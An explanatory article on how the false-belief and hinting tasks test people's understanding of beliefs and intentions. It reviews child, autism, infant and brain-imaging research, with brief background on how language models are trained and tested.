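# The hinting task and the false-belief task: how they test the reading of intentions and beliefs in people and in language models

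## Beliefs, intentions and the idea of testing for them

Theory of mind, or mentalizing, is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to someone and to use them to explain or predict what that person does. People do this all the time, mostly without noticing. For example, a neighbour who sees a woman patting her coat pockets at her front door assumes that she wants her keys and thinks they are in her coat. Psychologists have devised dozens of tests for this ability. Researchers now also use two of them, the false-belief task from child psychology and the hinting task from schizophrenia research, to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. How to interpret a score on either test depends a good deal on the problem its inventors wanted to solve.

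### Theory of mind and mistaken beliefs

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, that is, whether it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system for attributing them can be used to predict behaviour. They left open whether a chimpanzee's theory would be good or complete.

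Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with years of laboratory training. She watched four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to reach bananas that hung from the ceiling in one tape and lay outside the bars in another. After each tape, the trainer offered Sarah two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on one problem, in which a box full of cement blocks stood in the way. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to reach them. They also considered that she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she herself would have done in that cage.

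The philosopher Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, was one of several commentators who also pointed out that correctly predicting what someone will do is not enough to show that the predictor has thought about that person's mind. Bloom and German (2000) illustrate this in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose Ruth knows that there is chocolate in the basket, and she sees Bill hunting for food. She expects him to look in the basket. She may expect this because she thinks Bill believes the chocolate is there, or simply because the chocolate is there. As long as Bill's belief is true, both ways of reasoning lead to the same prediction, so we cannot tell which one Ruth used, however many correct predictions she makes.

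Now suppose Bill wrongly thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard, and Ruth knows he thinks this. She will expect him to go to the basket if she relies on where the chocolate is, but to the cupboard if she relies on what he believes. Mistaken beliefs became the test case because they make these two predictions differ. Sarah's banana tapes involved no mistaken belief, since the actor saw the cage as it was.

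A creature that doesn't understand false belief may still understand other mental states, such as wanting and knowing. Thirty years after the original article, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. However, Kano et al. (2019) report in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate* that great apes have since passed several false-belief tests adapted from work with human infants.

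Dennett's own example was a Punch and Judy show. Punch throws around a box to punish Judy, who he believes is inside. The children in the audience have seen her sneak out, and they squeal with delight before he discovers his mistake. Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) point out in *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations* that Dennett wanted a natural and ideally wordless test like this, and did not imagine an experimenter interrogating a child. According to the notes to *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an interview with him on the podcast Neurodiving, he thought verbal questions would make the results impossible to interpret. Psychologists mostly used verbal tests instead. The standard false-belief task and the hinting task both consist of stories and questions, which also makes them easy to give to a language model.

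Beliefs can be about other beliefs. If John thinks he will win, he has a first-order belief, which is a belief about the world. If Mary thinks that John thinks he will win, she has a second-order belief, which is a belief about another person's belief. The nesting can continue, although Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

### Hints and what speakers mean

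Bill can believe that the chocolate is in the cupboard without wanting anyone to know it. Conversation involves a different kind of mental state, the intention to communicate something to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a woman who looks at her watch. She may just want to know the time, or she may be letting her companion know that they ought to leave. She acts intentionally either way, but she means something by it only if she is signalling to her companion.

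Indirect requests, which ask for something without saying so, depend on communicative intentions of this kind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, give the example of a man next to a closed window whose friend remarks, "It's a bit hot in here". The friend would like the window open, but her sentence literally describes only the temperature.

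In *Indirect speech acts*, the philosopher John Searle (1979) observes that in hints, what the speaker means differs from what the sentence means. In one important class of cases, the speaker means what she says but also means something more. The friend is stating that the room is hot, and by stating it she also makes a request.

The usual explanation of how the hearer gets from the statement to the request goes back to the philosopher of language Paul Grice. One of the two parts of his account concerns what it is to mean something. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes it, a speaker who means something by a remark intends to produce an effect in the hearer, intends the hearer to recognise that intention, and intends that recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for responding. The effect is a belief for an ordinary statement and an action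 for a request.

The demand for recognition separates telling someone something from merely causing them to believe it. A man might leave another man's handkerchief at a murder scene to mislead the detective. He intends the detective to form a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan works only if the detective doesn't recognize his intention. The friend by the window, by contrast, wants the hearer to recognize her intention, and her hint fails if he doesn't.

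The other part of Grice's account concerns the reasoning by which a hearer recovers what a speaker has left unsaid. Grice supposed that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate: to give the right amount of information, to speak truthfully, to be relevant and to be clear. Applied to the window, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. She has said that the room is hot. I can feel that for myself, so as a piece of news it is close to useless.
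2. I have no reason to think that she has stopped cooperating, so the remark must have some point.
3. It would have a point if she wanted the room cooler, and I am the one standing next to the window.
4. She knows that I can work this out, and she has done nothing to stop me.
5. So she is asking me to open the window.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) distinguishes decoding words by rule from a looser kind of inference that goes beyond what the words and the basic facts establish. Understanding a hint takes this looser inference rather than deduction. A friend who has hinted that she wants the window opened could add "but leave the window, there's a wasp outside", and she would withdraw the request without contradicting herself. This affects testing, because a story that establishes what a character saw and missed usually also settles what she wrongly believes,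 whereas a hint has only a best interpretation, and somebody has to judge whether an answer is close enough to it.

Hearers may not actually go through Grice's steps. His communicative intention is an intention about the recognition of an intention, and critics have questioned whether the account is psychologically plausible. Someone who has often heard people complain about the heat just before a window was opened might recognize such a complaint as a request from habit. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe an ongoing disagreement in which some researchers hold that understanding non-literal speech is closely tied to theory of mind, and others hold that one ability can exist without the other. The assumption that the false-belief task and the hinting task measure the same thing is therefore contested.

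### What makes a psychological test good

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. Psychologists check whether people who do well on some items tend to do well on the rest (internal consistency), and whether people get similar scores when they take the test again (test-retest reliability). When a human judge marks the answers, they also compare the marks of two judges. Moll and colleagues filmed small children watching a puppet show and had raters look for signs of tension. They compared two raters' judgments for half of the children in their first experiment, and the raters disagreed on 4 of 64 trials.

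A test is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. A reliable measure isn't necessarily valid. An adult's shoe size hardly changes from one week to the next, but it is not a valid measure of vocabulary. According to Hu and colleagues, people taking a theory of mind test can be right for the wrong reasons or wrong for the wrong reasons. For example, a child who loses track of a long story may fail a question about a character's beliefs despite having no trouble understanding beliefs.

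Hu and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with an imagined robot that takes the mirror test. In this test, an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and watches whether the animal touches its own head when it sees its reflection. An engineer programs the robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view, so it passes without recognising anything. Hu and colleagues think this is no reason to throw out the mirror test, since the robot's trick doesn't suggest that people pass in the same way. If they are right, a test can be valid for one kind of test-taker but not for another, and evidence about children or patients doesn't automatically carry over to a machine.

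One defence against false successes is a control condition, a version of the task that differs from the main one only in the feature of interest. In the puppet study, Moll and colleagues tested whether two-and-a-half-year-olds feel suspense when a puppet is about to discover that she is mistaken. In their first experiment, a spiteful second puppet spoiled the heroine's things while she was away. The children showed tension on 53 per cent of the trials in which she came back with a false belief, against 9 per cent when she had no particular expectation. Another group saw both the false-belief version and one in which the heroine had watched the damage happen and so had a true belief. These children were about as tense with the true belief (28 per cent of trials) as with the false one (31 per cent), so the first result is not clear evidence that children were responding to the false belief.

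The children may have felt sorry for her. When the researchers repeated the study with accidental damage instead of spite, the children this time showed tension on 44 per cent of false-belief trials and 6 per cent of true-belief trials. Without the true-belief control, the first experiment would have seemed like good evidence for a conclusion it did not support.

A ceiling effect occurs when so many people score at or near the maximum that the test can't distinguish between them. Sums below ten will identify a child who has not learned to add, but they can't be used to rank numerate adults. Ceilings also make reliability harder to establish. If nearly everyone gets 19 or 20 out of 20, a single slip on a second sitting can move someone from the top of the ranking to near the bottom, so the two sets of scores may correlate poorly even though few have changed.

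### Language models as test-takers

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable values, often many billions of them. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training. To produce text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

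The prompt is the text that the model receives, including the instructions, a story, a question and anything said earlier in the conversation. A session is one fresh conversation. Strachan and colleagues gave each test to each model in fifteen separate chats. No chat retained anything from the others, so they could treat each one as an independent observation, like a human participant. The comparison is limited because all fifteen sessions run on the same network, whereas fifteen people have had different upbringings.

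A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned chat model by training it further, or fine-tuning it, on examples of requests with suitable replies, and often also on human judgements of which replies are better. Hu and colleagues suggest that this training may indirectly make replies conform more closely to Grice's cooperative principles, which would matter for a test of hints.

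A reasoning model has had extra training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In a false-belief task, it can first write down who was in the room and who saw what, then use those notes to answer. A chat model without that training often starts answering straight away. The distinction isn't sharp, since many current models can work either way, and a chat model will often write out steps if prompted to.

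The false-belief task, best known from the story of Sally and Anne, tests whether someone can say what another person will think or do because of a mistaken belief. The hinting task tests whether someone can say what a speaker wants when the speaker only hints at it.

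## How a false-belief trial is built and scored

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the story behind most false-belief tests in 1983. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells it roughly like this. A boy, Maxi, puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes off to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, where will he look for his chocolate?

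### The unexpected-transfer story

In an unexpected-transfer story, someone moves an object while a character is away. Each event is there for a reason:

1. Maxi puts the chocolate in the cupboard himself. This gives him a belief about where it is, and the child taking the test sees him acquire it.
2. Maxi leaves. From now on the child can learn things that he can't.
3. His mother moves the chocolate. Maxi's belief becomes false, although nothing about Maxi has changed. The move has to come as a surprise to him. If his mother always tidied chocolate into the drawer, he might expect to find it there.
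4. Maxi returns, and the experimenter asks where he will look. The chocolate is still out of sight, so he has only his belief to go on. A child who answers from that belief says "the cupboard", and one who answers from the facts says "the drawer".

Wimmer and Perner told two stories of this kind to children aged three to nine. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, but 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine did. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological traits, reproduces the abstract of their article.

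Later in the stories, the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. To mislead the rival, Maxi should name the drawer, where the chocolate really is, because he thinks it is in the cupboard. Children who had correctly said where he would search also answered these follow-up questions correctly 85 per cent of the time, whatever their age. That is some evidence that they were working from his belief, since repeating "the cupboard" would have been wrong when he wanted to mislead the rival.

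Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified the story in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, and their version became the standard one. They acted it out with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally comes back. The researchers tested 61 children: 20 with autism, 14 with Down syndrome and 27 with neither condition. They included the children with Down syndrome to test whether a general learning disability was enough to cause failure, and it was not, since 12 of the 14 passed (86 per cent). So did 23 of the 27 children with neither condition (85 per cent), but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did (20 per cent). One child's answer moves the pass rate by several percentage points in groups this small, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

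### Control questions

Experimenters usually ask two more questions to identify children who have lost track of the story. The memory question is "Where did Maxi put the chocolate?", and the reality question is "Where is the chocolate now?"

The two questions guard against different mistakes. A child may fail only because she has forgotten the cupboard and can't name it. If she never noticed the move, she thinks the chocolate is still in the cupboard, so she correctly says that Maxi will look there without considering what he believes.

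In either case the answer to the test question is hard to interpret. Some researchers drop the child from the analysis, and others count her as failing. If 20 children take the test, 4 miss a control question, and 10 of the other 16 answer the test question correctly, the pass rate is 63 per cent when the four are dropped and 50 per cent when they are counted as failures. Dropping children makes sense when researchers want to know whether those who followed the story understand belief. But if many are dropped, those who remain may be unusually attentive or verbally able for their age.

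Forgetting explains only a small part of children's errors. Wimmer and Perner's four- to six-year-olds had forgotten the original location in about 20 per cent of the cases where they gave a wrong answer. In the Sally-Anne experiment, all the children answered both control questions correctly, including the 16 autistic children who failed the test question.

### Unexpected contents and second-order beliefs

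Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) created a false belief without moving an object. An experimenter shows a child a Smarties tube and asks what is inside. The child says sweets. The experimenter opens the tube to reveal pencils, closes it again, and asks what another child who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. According to *Preschoolers represent others' false beliefs about emotions* (2021), four- and five-year-olds usually answer sweets, and three-year-olds answer pencils.

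In this unexpected-contents story, the label on the tube produces the mistaken belief. The child has just made that mistake herself, so the experimenter can also ask what she thought was in the tube before it was opened. Wellman and colleagues compared 117 sets of results on children's own past beliefs with 118 comparable sets on other people's, and found no difference in how well children answered. A three-year-old who said "Smarties" a minute ago is likely to report that she thought all along there were pencils in the tube.

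Perner and colleagues also tested whether three-year-olds fail because they forget the key facts, don't understand why anyone would expect sweets, or misinterpret the question. The younger three-year-olds still struggled when they remembered the facts and when the experimenters made the expectation more explicit.

Older children need a harder story, such as the one Perner and Wimmer (1985) devised to test second-order beliefs. John and Mary are in a park, where a man is selling ice cream from a van. Mary goes home for money, thinking that the van will stay. The man then tells John that he is moving to the church. On his way, he passes Mary's house and tells her too, but John doesn't know this. Later, John hears that Mary has gone to buy an ice cream. The child is asked where John thinks Mary has gone.

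The correct answer is the park. The van is at the church, and both John and Mary know it, so a child who answers from the facts, or from what either of them believes about the van, will say "the church". To answer correctly, the child must work out what John thinks Mary believes. Perner and Wimmer found that children could do this from about age six or seven if the experimenter prompted them to consider what John thought Mary believed.

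### True-belief controls

A child who always names the place where the character left the object will pass every unexpected-transfer story without thinking about beliefs. Researchers can detect this with a true-belief control, which is the same story except that the character watches the object move. The right answer is then the second place, so the child gets it wrong.

Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, explain that researchers originally used these controls with children under four, to check that those who failed the false-belief story could follow a plot, which they generally could. Surprisingly, at around four, just as children start to pass the false-belief story, they start to fail the true-belief one. They predict that the character will go to the first place even though she saw the object being moved from there. Only from about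 eight to ten do they reliably pass both.

Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven by video call. Each child saw one false-belief story, then two true-belief stories in which a cat watches a flower move from one box to another. Of the 117 children who passed the false-belief story, those who got the ordinary true-belief version answered only about 20 per cent of its questions correctly, well below chance.

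The researchers then varied the true-belief stories in two ways. In some, the cat stayed after the move, the experimenter reminded the child that it had been watching, and the experimenter asked where it would look, leaving out the word "first". Others also included a cow that had missed the move, and the experimenter asked about both animals. Either change raised the children's scores above chance.

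There are two rival explanations. The psychologist William Fabricius and colleagues think that children of this age apply a simple rule that whoever can't see the object will go to the wrong place. In the ordinary version, the cat goes away and comes back to two closed boxes, so children using the rule expect it to choose the wrong one. Schidelko and Rakoczy think that the children understand belief but look for a catch because they are puzzled that an adult would ask something so obvious. On their account, the cow gives the adult a reason to ask.

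The version in which the cat leaves and the cow has missed the move is the most informative, because a child following Fabricius's rule would predict that both animals will go to the wrong box. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (Rakoczy and Schidelko, 2026) answers a reanalysis by Fabricius and reports that, among children who had passed the initial false-belief story, every age group answered at least 75 per cent of this version's true-belief questions correctly. Rakoczy and Schidelko acknowledge that this analysis was formally exploratory, since they had not spelled out its importance when they registered the study. Still, a child can evidently fail a true-belief control because of how the experimenter tells the story and asks the question.

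### Passing by luck

A child who guesses between two places will pass one story half the time. She has a 25 per cent chance (½ × ½) of passing two in a row, and each further story halves her chances again. Requiring a child to pass more stories therefore excludes more guessers, but it also fails more children who understand the task and occasionally slip. The last column is for a child who gets any one story right 90 per cent of the time.

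| Stories, all of which the child must pass | Guesser passes | Child who is right 90% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 66% |

If a tester allowed one mistake in four, the second child would pass 95 per cent of the time, but 31 per cent of guessers would pass too. By the same arithmetic, a guesser who is asked a false-belief question and a true-belief question gets both right a quarter of the time.

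This assumes that a child who doesn't understand false belief picks a place at random, but young children mostly don't guess. If Wimmer and Perner's three-year-olds had been guessing, about a quarter should have got both stories right, and none did. They consistently chose the place where the object really was.

Other ways of answering without understanding belief can do much better than chance. A child who knows only that Maxi will get it wrong passes every two-place story, because there is only one wrong place to choose. Adding more two-place stories won't reveal this, but adding a third place will. Medical Xpress (2021) describes experiments in which Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue box and his mother moves it to a green one, while a red box stays empty. Young children picked blue half the time and red half the time. Fabricius concludes that the two-place story doesn't test theory of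 mind at all. Whether or not he is right, a third box is an easy precaution that researchers have rarely taken. Wellman and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the conditions they reviewed offered only two options.

### How performance changes with age

By the late 1990s researchers had run so many versions of the task that they disagreed about whether there was much of an age trend. Wellman and colleagues collected 77 reports describing 178 studies and pooled data from 143 of them, with more than 4,000 children in all. Their unit of analysis was the condition, meaning one group of children taking one version of the task, and they had 591 conditions. For the main analyses they kept those in which the children were close in age, more than 80 per cent answered the control questions correctly, and the researchers had dropped fewer than 20 per cent of the children.

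At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, children gave the wrong answer more than 80 per cent of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time. The odds of a correct answer (right answers for each wrong one) rose by a factor of 2.94 with each additional year of age, which works out to about 75 per cent correct at 56 months and about 90 per cent at 68 months. Up to about 41 months children did significantly worse than chance, and from 48 months they did significantly better.

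The 50 per cent success rate at 44 months could mean that every child is guessing, or that half understand false belief and the other half make the usual mistake. A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by giving each child two stories. About half the children will get exactly one story right if they are all guessing, but almost none will if the group is a mixture.

Some changes to the task help. Wellman and colleagues found that children did better when:

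- the story said that someone had moved the object in order to trick the character;
- the child helped to make the switch;
- the object was gone by the time of the question, for example because someone had eaten the chocolate;
- the experimenter stated the character's belief outright or showed it in a picture.

Each of these would raise a group from 50 per cent correct to between 66 and 68 per cent. They helped older and younger children about equally, so the age curve rose but kept its shape. Even with the most favourable combination, children did not score significantly above chance until 40 months. This is evidence against the idea that very young children understand false belief and fail only because the standard task is confusing, at least when the test requires an explicit answer.

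A reference to time in the question ("When Maxi comes back, where will he look first?") helped only the older children. Many other details made no measurable difference, including the type of story (unexpected transfer or unexpected contents), the type of question (where the character would look, what he would think or what he would say) and the type of character (a real person, a doll or a drawing).

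Scores differed by country. At an age when American children were right half the time, Australian children were right 69 per cent of the time and Japanese children 40 per cent. But scores rose with age at a similar rate everywhere, including among Baka hunter-gatherers in Africa and Quechua speakers in Peru.

### Measuring the size of the error

Adults nearly always pass these stories, so a pass/fail score can't show whether some find it harder than others to set aside what they know. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013), in *Measuring Beliefs in Centimeters*, replaced the two hiding places with a single long box full of Styrofoam pellets. A character buries an object in the box and leaves, and someone else digs it up and reburies it further along. The participant works on a *Where's Waldo?* puzzle, so that she can't keep her eyes on the spot, and then points to where the character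 will look. The score is the distance in centimetres between her answer and the first hiding place, and is positive if she errs towards the object's real location.

A participant can also miss because she doesn't remember the first spot exactly. Sommerville and colleagues therefore included stories in their second experiment that ended with a memory question about where the character had put the object. The two hiding places were always 36 centimetres apart. On the belief question, three-year-olds erred by an average of 31.6 centimetres towards the real location, five-year-olds by 27.2 and adults by 8.9. On the memory question, the averages were 25.4, 22.6 and 0.7.

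So most of the children's error came from memory rather than from reasoning about beliefs. Subtracting the memory error leaves about 6 centimetres for three-year-olds, 5 for five-year-olds (a difference that was not statistically significant) and 8 for adults. On these figures, the part of the error that comes from thinking about another person does not shrink with age. Children who passed a standard transfer story did make smaller errors in the sandbox, even after the researchers allowed for age and memory, so the two tasks overlap. But *False-belief reasoning from 3 to 92 years of age*, which also used the sandbox and took memory into account, reports no clear improvement over the preschool years, when scores on the standard task climb fastest. The only significant difference it found was that older adults made larger errors than younger ones.

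The effect is also fragile in young adults. In *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self–other and memory–belief distinctions*, Samuel, Legg and colleagues (2018) gave an online version to 153 people in Britain. Participants' typical error towards the object's real location was 2.4 per cent of the length of the box, both when they said where they themselves remembered the character burying the object and when they said where the character believed it was. The error was 2.0 per cent when they predicted where the character would look. Samuel and colleagues concluded that the sandbox task may not be sensitive enough to detect consistent effects of reasoning about other minds in young adults.

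## What the false-belief task measures in people

Most of the children's error in the sandbox task came from ordinary forgetting. The standard false-belief story also uses abilities that have little to do with beliefs. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much those abilities explain why most children fail at three and pass at four or five.

### What a correct answer requires

To answer "the basket" after hearing the story of Sally and Anne, a child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally couldn't have seen the marble move, and remember both hiding places. The child also has to understand what the experimenter is asking and resist answering with the place where she knows the marble is.

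As Bloom and German point out, a child can easily misread "Where will Sally look?" as "Where should Sally look?" and helpfully answer "the box". Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* that children see the adult experimenter as a teacher and interpret the question according to what they think a teacher wants to know.

Alan Leslie argues that every false-belief story requires inhibition, which means holding back a response that comes readily to mind. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so if you know nothing else about a person, your best guess is that she believes whatever is the case. Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005) turned this idea into a model. One mental process generates beliefs that Sally might hold, and another selects the true one unless the child inhibits it. A three-year-old could therefore understand that beliefs can be false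 and still be unable to set the true one aside.

The model predicts that a story will be harder if Sally wants to avoid something. Suppose she is afraid of frogs, and a frog hops from the basket to the box while she is out. She will avoid the basket and go to the box. To predict this, the child has to set aside where the frog really is, and then also rule out the place where Sally thinks it is. Leslie and colleagues found that children have much more trouble with such stories than with ordinary ones. A child who passes the marble story but fails the frog story evidently has some grasp of false belief, so the failure must have another cause.

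But inhibition probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, Perner, Lang and Kloo tested 56 children aged three to six on a card-sorting game in which the sorting rule changes partway through, for instance from colour to shape. Scores on the game correlated at .65 (1 is a perfect correlation) with scores on the usual false-belief question, and just as strongly with scores on a version in which the child explains a character's mistaken action instead of predicting it. The explanation version is supposed to need much less inhibition, so its correlation should have been weaker if inhibition were the only link. However, children of this age improve at almost everything with age, which would produce some correlation anyway.

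*Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes two camps. Empiricists think children acquire the concept of belief at about four. Nativists think younger children already have the concept but fail because they don't yet have the attention and self-control the task requires.

### Bloom and German's two arguments

Bloom and German gave two reasons to stop using the task as the test of theory of mind. One is that passing takes more than theory of mind. Besides the demands already described, they cite tasks that three-year-olds fail even though no beliefs are involved. In Roth and Leslie's "screens" task, an experimenter puts a marble in a box and hides the box and a basket behind a screen. She then sets out a second box and basket in front of the screen, puts another marble in that box and moves it to that basket. Three-year-olds answer wrongly when asked where the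 marble behind the screen is. Young children also do badly when asked where an object would be now if some event had not happened. A child who can't do these tasks might fail the Sally-Anne story for the same reason.

Researchers had tried making the task easier, with clearer questions or memory aids. According to Bloom and German, such changes lower the age of passing by about six months to a year. The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that this was at best evidence of a "fragile and fragmentary" understanding in some three-year-olds. The meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues gives her some support, since children under 40 months didn't score above chance on even the most favourable version. But Bloom and German also argued that no redesign can remove the difficulty of reasoning about a false belief. We therefore can't tell from the age trend alone whether younger children lack the concept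 of belief or can't yet apply it.

Their other reason is that theory of mind involves more than passing the task. In an experiment by O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, with a parent either present or out of the room. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and point to it if the parent had been absent. Children under two can also join in pretend play and copy what someone was trying to do rather than what the person did.

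Bloom and German add that three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail the task, but the three-year-olds are far better at communicating, pretending and influencing other people. The claim that both groups simply lack a theory of mind can't explain this difference.

A defender of the task can accept all this evidence. O'Neill's two-year-olds may have understood that someone who was out of the room needs to be told things, without understanding that she might believe something untrue. Schidelko and Rakoczy see the core of theory of mind as representing how other people represent the world, which the false-belief task is meant to test. The disagreement is partly about what to call a theory of mind. If the term covers intentions and desires as well as beliefs, as it usually does, Bloom and German are right that a child can fail the task and still have much of it.

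They didn't want to abolish the task. They thought passing it was informative, even though researchers could learn little from a failure, and that it would be "big news" if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed.

### False photographs and brain imaging

In 1990 Deborah Zaitchik published a version of the task that replaced the person with a camera. For example, an experimenter takes an instant photograph of a marble in a basket and then moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where the marble is in the photograph. As with Sally, the right answer is the old location, but nobody has a mistaken belief.

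Three-year-olds fail this task too, which suggests that their trouble with the false-belief task isn't specific to reasoning about minds. In the studies that Bloom and German cite, however, older autistic children passed the photograph and screens tasks but failed the standard false-belief task, so their difficulty seems to involve beliefs.

The comparison is imperfect because the photograph accurately records an earlier moment, whereas Sally is wrong about where the marble is now. A signpost that still points to where the ice-cream van used to be is a closer match, since it misrepresents the present. Schidelko and Rakoczy note that children tend to master false-belief tasks together with other tasks that require an understanding of misrepresentation. This fits the idea that children develop a general understanding of representation at around four, which they apply to signs as well as people.

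Neuroscientists have used the same comparison with adults in brain scanners. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), which tests language models with false photographs, summarises the human evidence. The right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the head where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responds substantially more to stories about false beliefs than to stories in which a photograph, map or sign carries the same content. Its activity also reflects what the participant thinks someone believes, whether or not the belief is true. Many researchers conclude that people have brain mechanisms specialised for thinking about minds.

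False-belief and false-photograph stories may not be equally hard. In 2011 Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta found that adults read false-photograph stories more slowly and made more mistakes about what the photograph showed, especially if they had poor working memory. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction falls when working memory is under load, so the region might look more active during belief stories because photograph stories suppress it. It also responds when something unexpected catches a person's attention, so its activity doesn't necessarily mean that the person is reasoning about beliefs.

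Brain imaging hasn't explained why autistic children so often fail, either. In a doctoral dissertation, Zimmer cites large studies that found no measurable difference between autistic and non-autistic adults in how active these regions are. Bloom and German suggested that some autistic people fail because they can't acquire a theory of mind. Schidelko and Rakoczy mention the possibility that autistic people do badly partly because the tests require them to take the perspective of non-autistic characters.

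### Infants' looking behaviour

If three-year-olds fail because of the questions, a test without questions might show that children understand false beliefs earlier. In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman reached for a toy somewhere other than where she believed it was, including when that belief was false. They interpreted the longer looks as surprise.

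Southgate, Senju and Csibra followed in 2007 with a study of 25-month-olds that measured where the children looked while they waited for an actor to reach for a ball. The actor sat behind a panel with two windows, each above a box, and watched a puppet hide the ball. A light and a sound then signalled that she was about to reach through one of the windows. In the test, the puppet removed the ball from the scene while the actor was looking elsewhere.

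The researchers used two versions to rule out simpler explanations. In one, the actor saw the puppet put the ball in the left box and then move it to the right box before she turned away. In the other, she saw the puppet put the ball in the left box, and after she turned away, the puppet moved it to the right box and then removed it. A child who looks at the last place that held the ball would look to the right in both versions, but the actor expects to find it there only in the first. Most of the 20 children in the analysis looked at the window that matched her belief.

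Other teams had trouble repeating this result. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to find the effect in 48 two- to three-year-olds and again in 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest, using the original films with one sound changed. Their team included two of the original authors. In the main analysis, 22 of the 49 children looked first to the side that matched the actor's belief, about as many as expected by chance.

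In the practice trials, the actor could see where the ball was, so a child only had to expect her to reach for it. Only 49 of the 90 children with usable data (54 per cent) looked to the correct side. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the films don't reliably get two-year-olds to predict anything, so the films can't show whether they understand false beliefs.

ManyBabies, an international consortium of infant researchers, designed a new test for its ManyBabies 2 project. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Participants watched animations in which one character chases another through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The team began with the distinction between knowledge and ignorance, which is simpler than the one between true and false belief. In the knowledge condition, the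 chaser saw the other character hide in one box and then switch to the other. In the ignorance condition, it saw none of this. Someone who keeps track of what the chaser knows should look towards the correct exit more in the knowledge condition.

The 703 adults did this clearly. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, expected the chaser to go to the right exit in the practice trials, so the films had solved the earlier problem. In the test, however, they looked towards the hidden character's real location more when the chaser was ignorant than when it knew. Zimmer, a researcher on the project, reports a Bayes factor of 21 for this difference in looking time, meaning the data were about 21 times as probable if the conditions differed as if they did not. The evidence from first looks was much weaker, with a Bayes factor of 2.4.

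Nobody had predicted this result, and it is hard to interpret. The chaser was away for longer in the ignorance condition, and Zimmer suggests that this difference or the complexity of the scene may have affected the toddlers. The team had also said in its plan that a negative result would not show that toddlers ignore what others know, because they might still take it into account in a simpler scene. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) count the project among several by the consortium whose results were null or the opposite of what was predicted. They add that testing more babies doesn't settle whether a long look means surprise, interest or confusion. The planned comparison of true and false beliefs is still to come.

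The scenes may also give children little reason to care what the character thinks. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, points out that most of these studies show a stranger looking for an object for her own benefit. Beliefs matter more when we judge how people treat one another. Throwing away a bag with someone's lunch in it is cruel if you know the lunch is there, but an honest mistake if you think the bag is empty. The infant studies don't yet establish whether children under three understand false beliefs.

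### Language

Children with better language tend to do better on false-belief tasks. In 2007 Milligan, Astington and Dack pooled 104 studies and found that early language ability predicted later false-belief scores more strongly than early false-belief scores predicted later language. Language could help children follow the test's stories and questions, or it could help them learn about beliefs.

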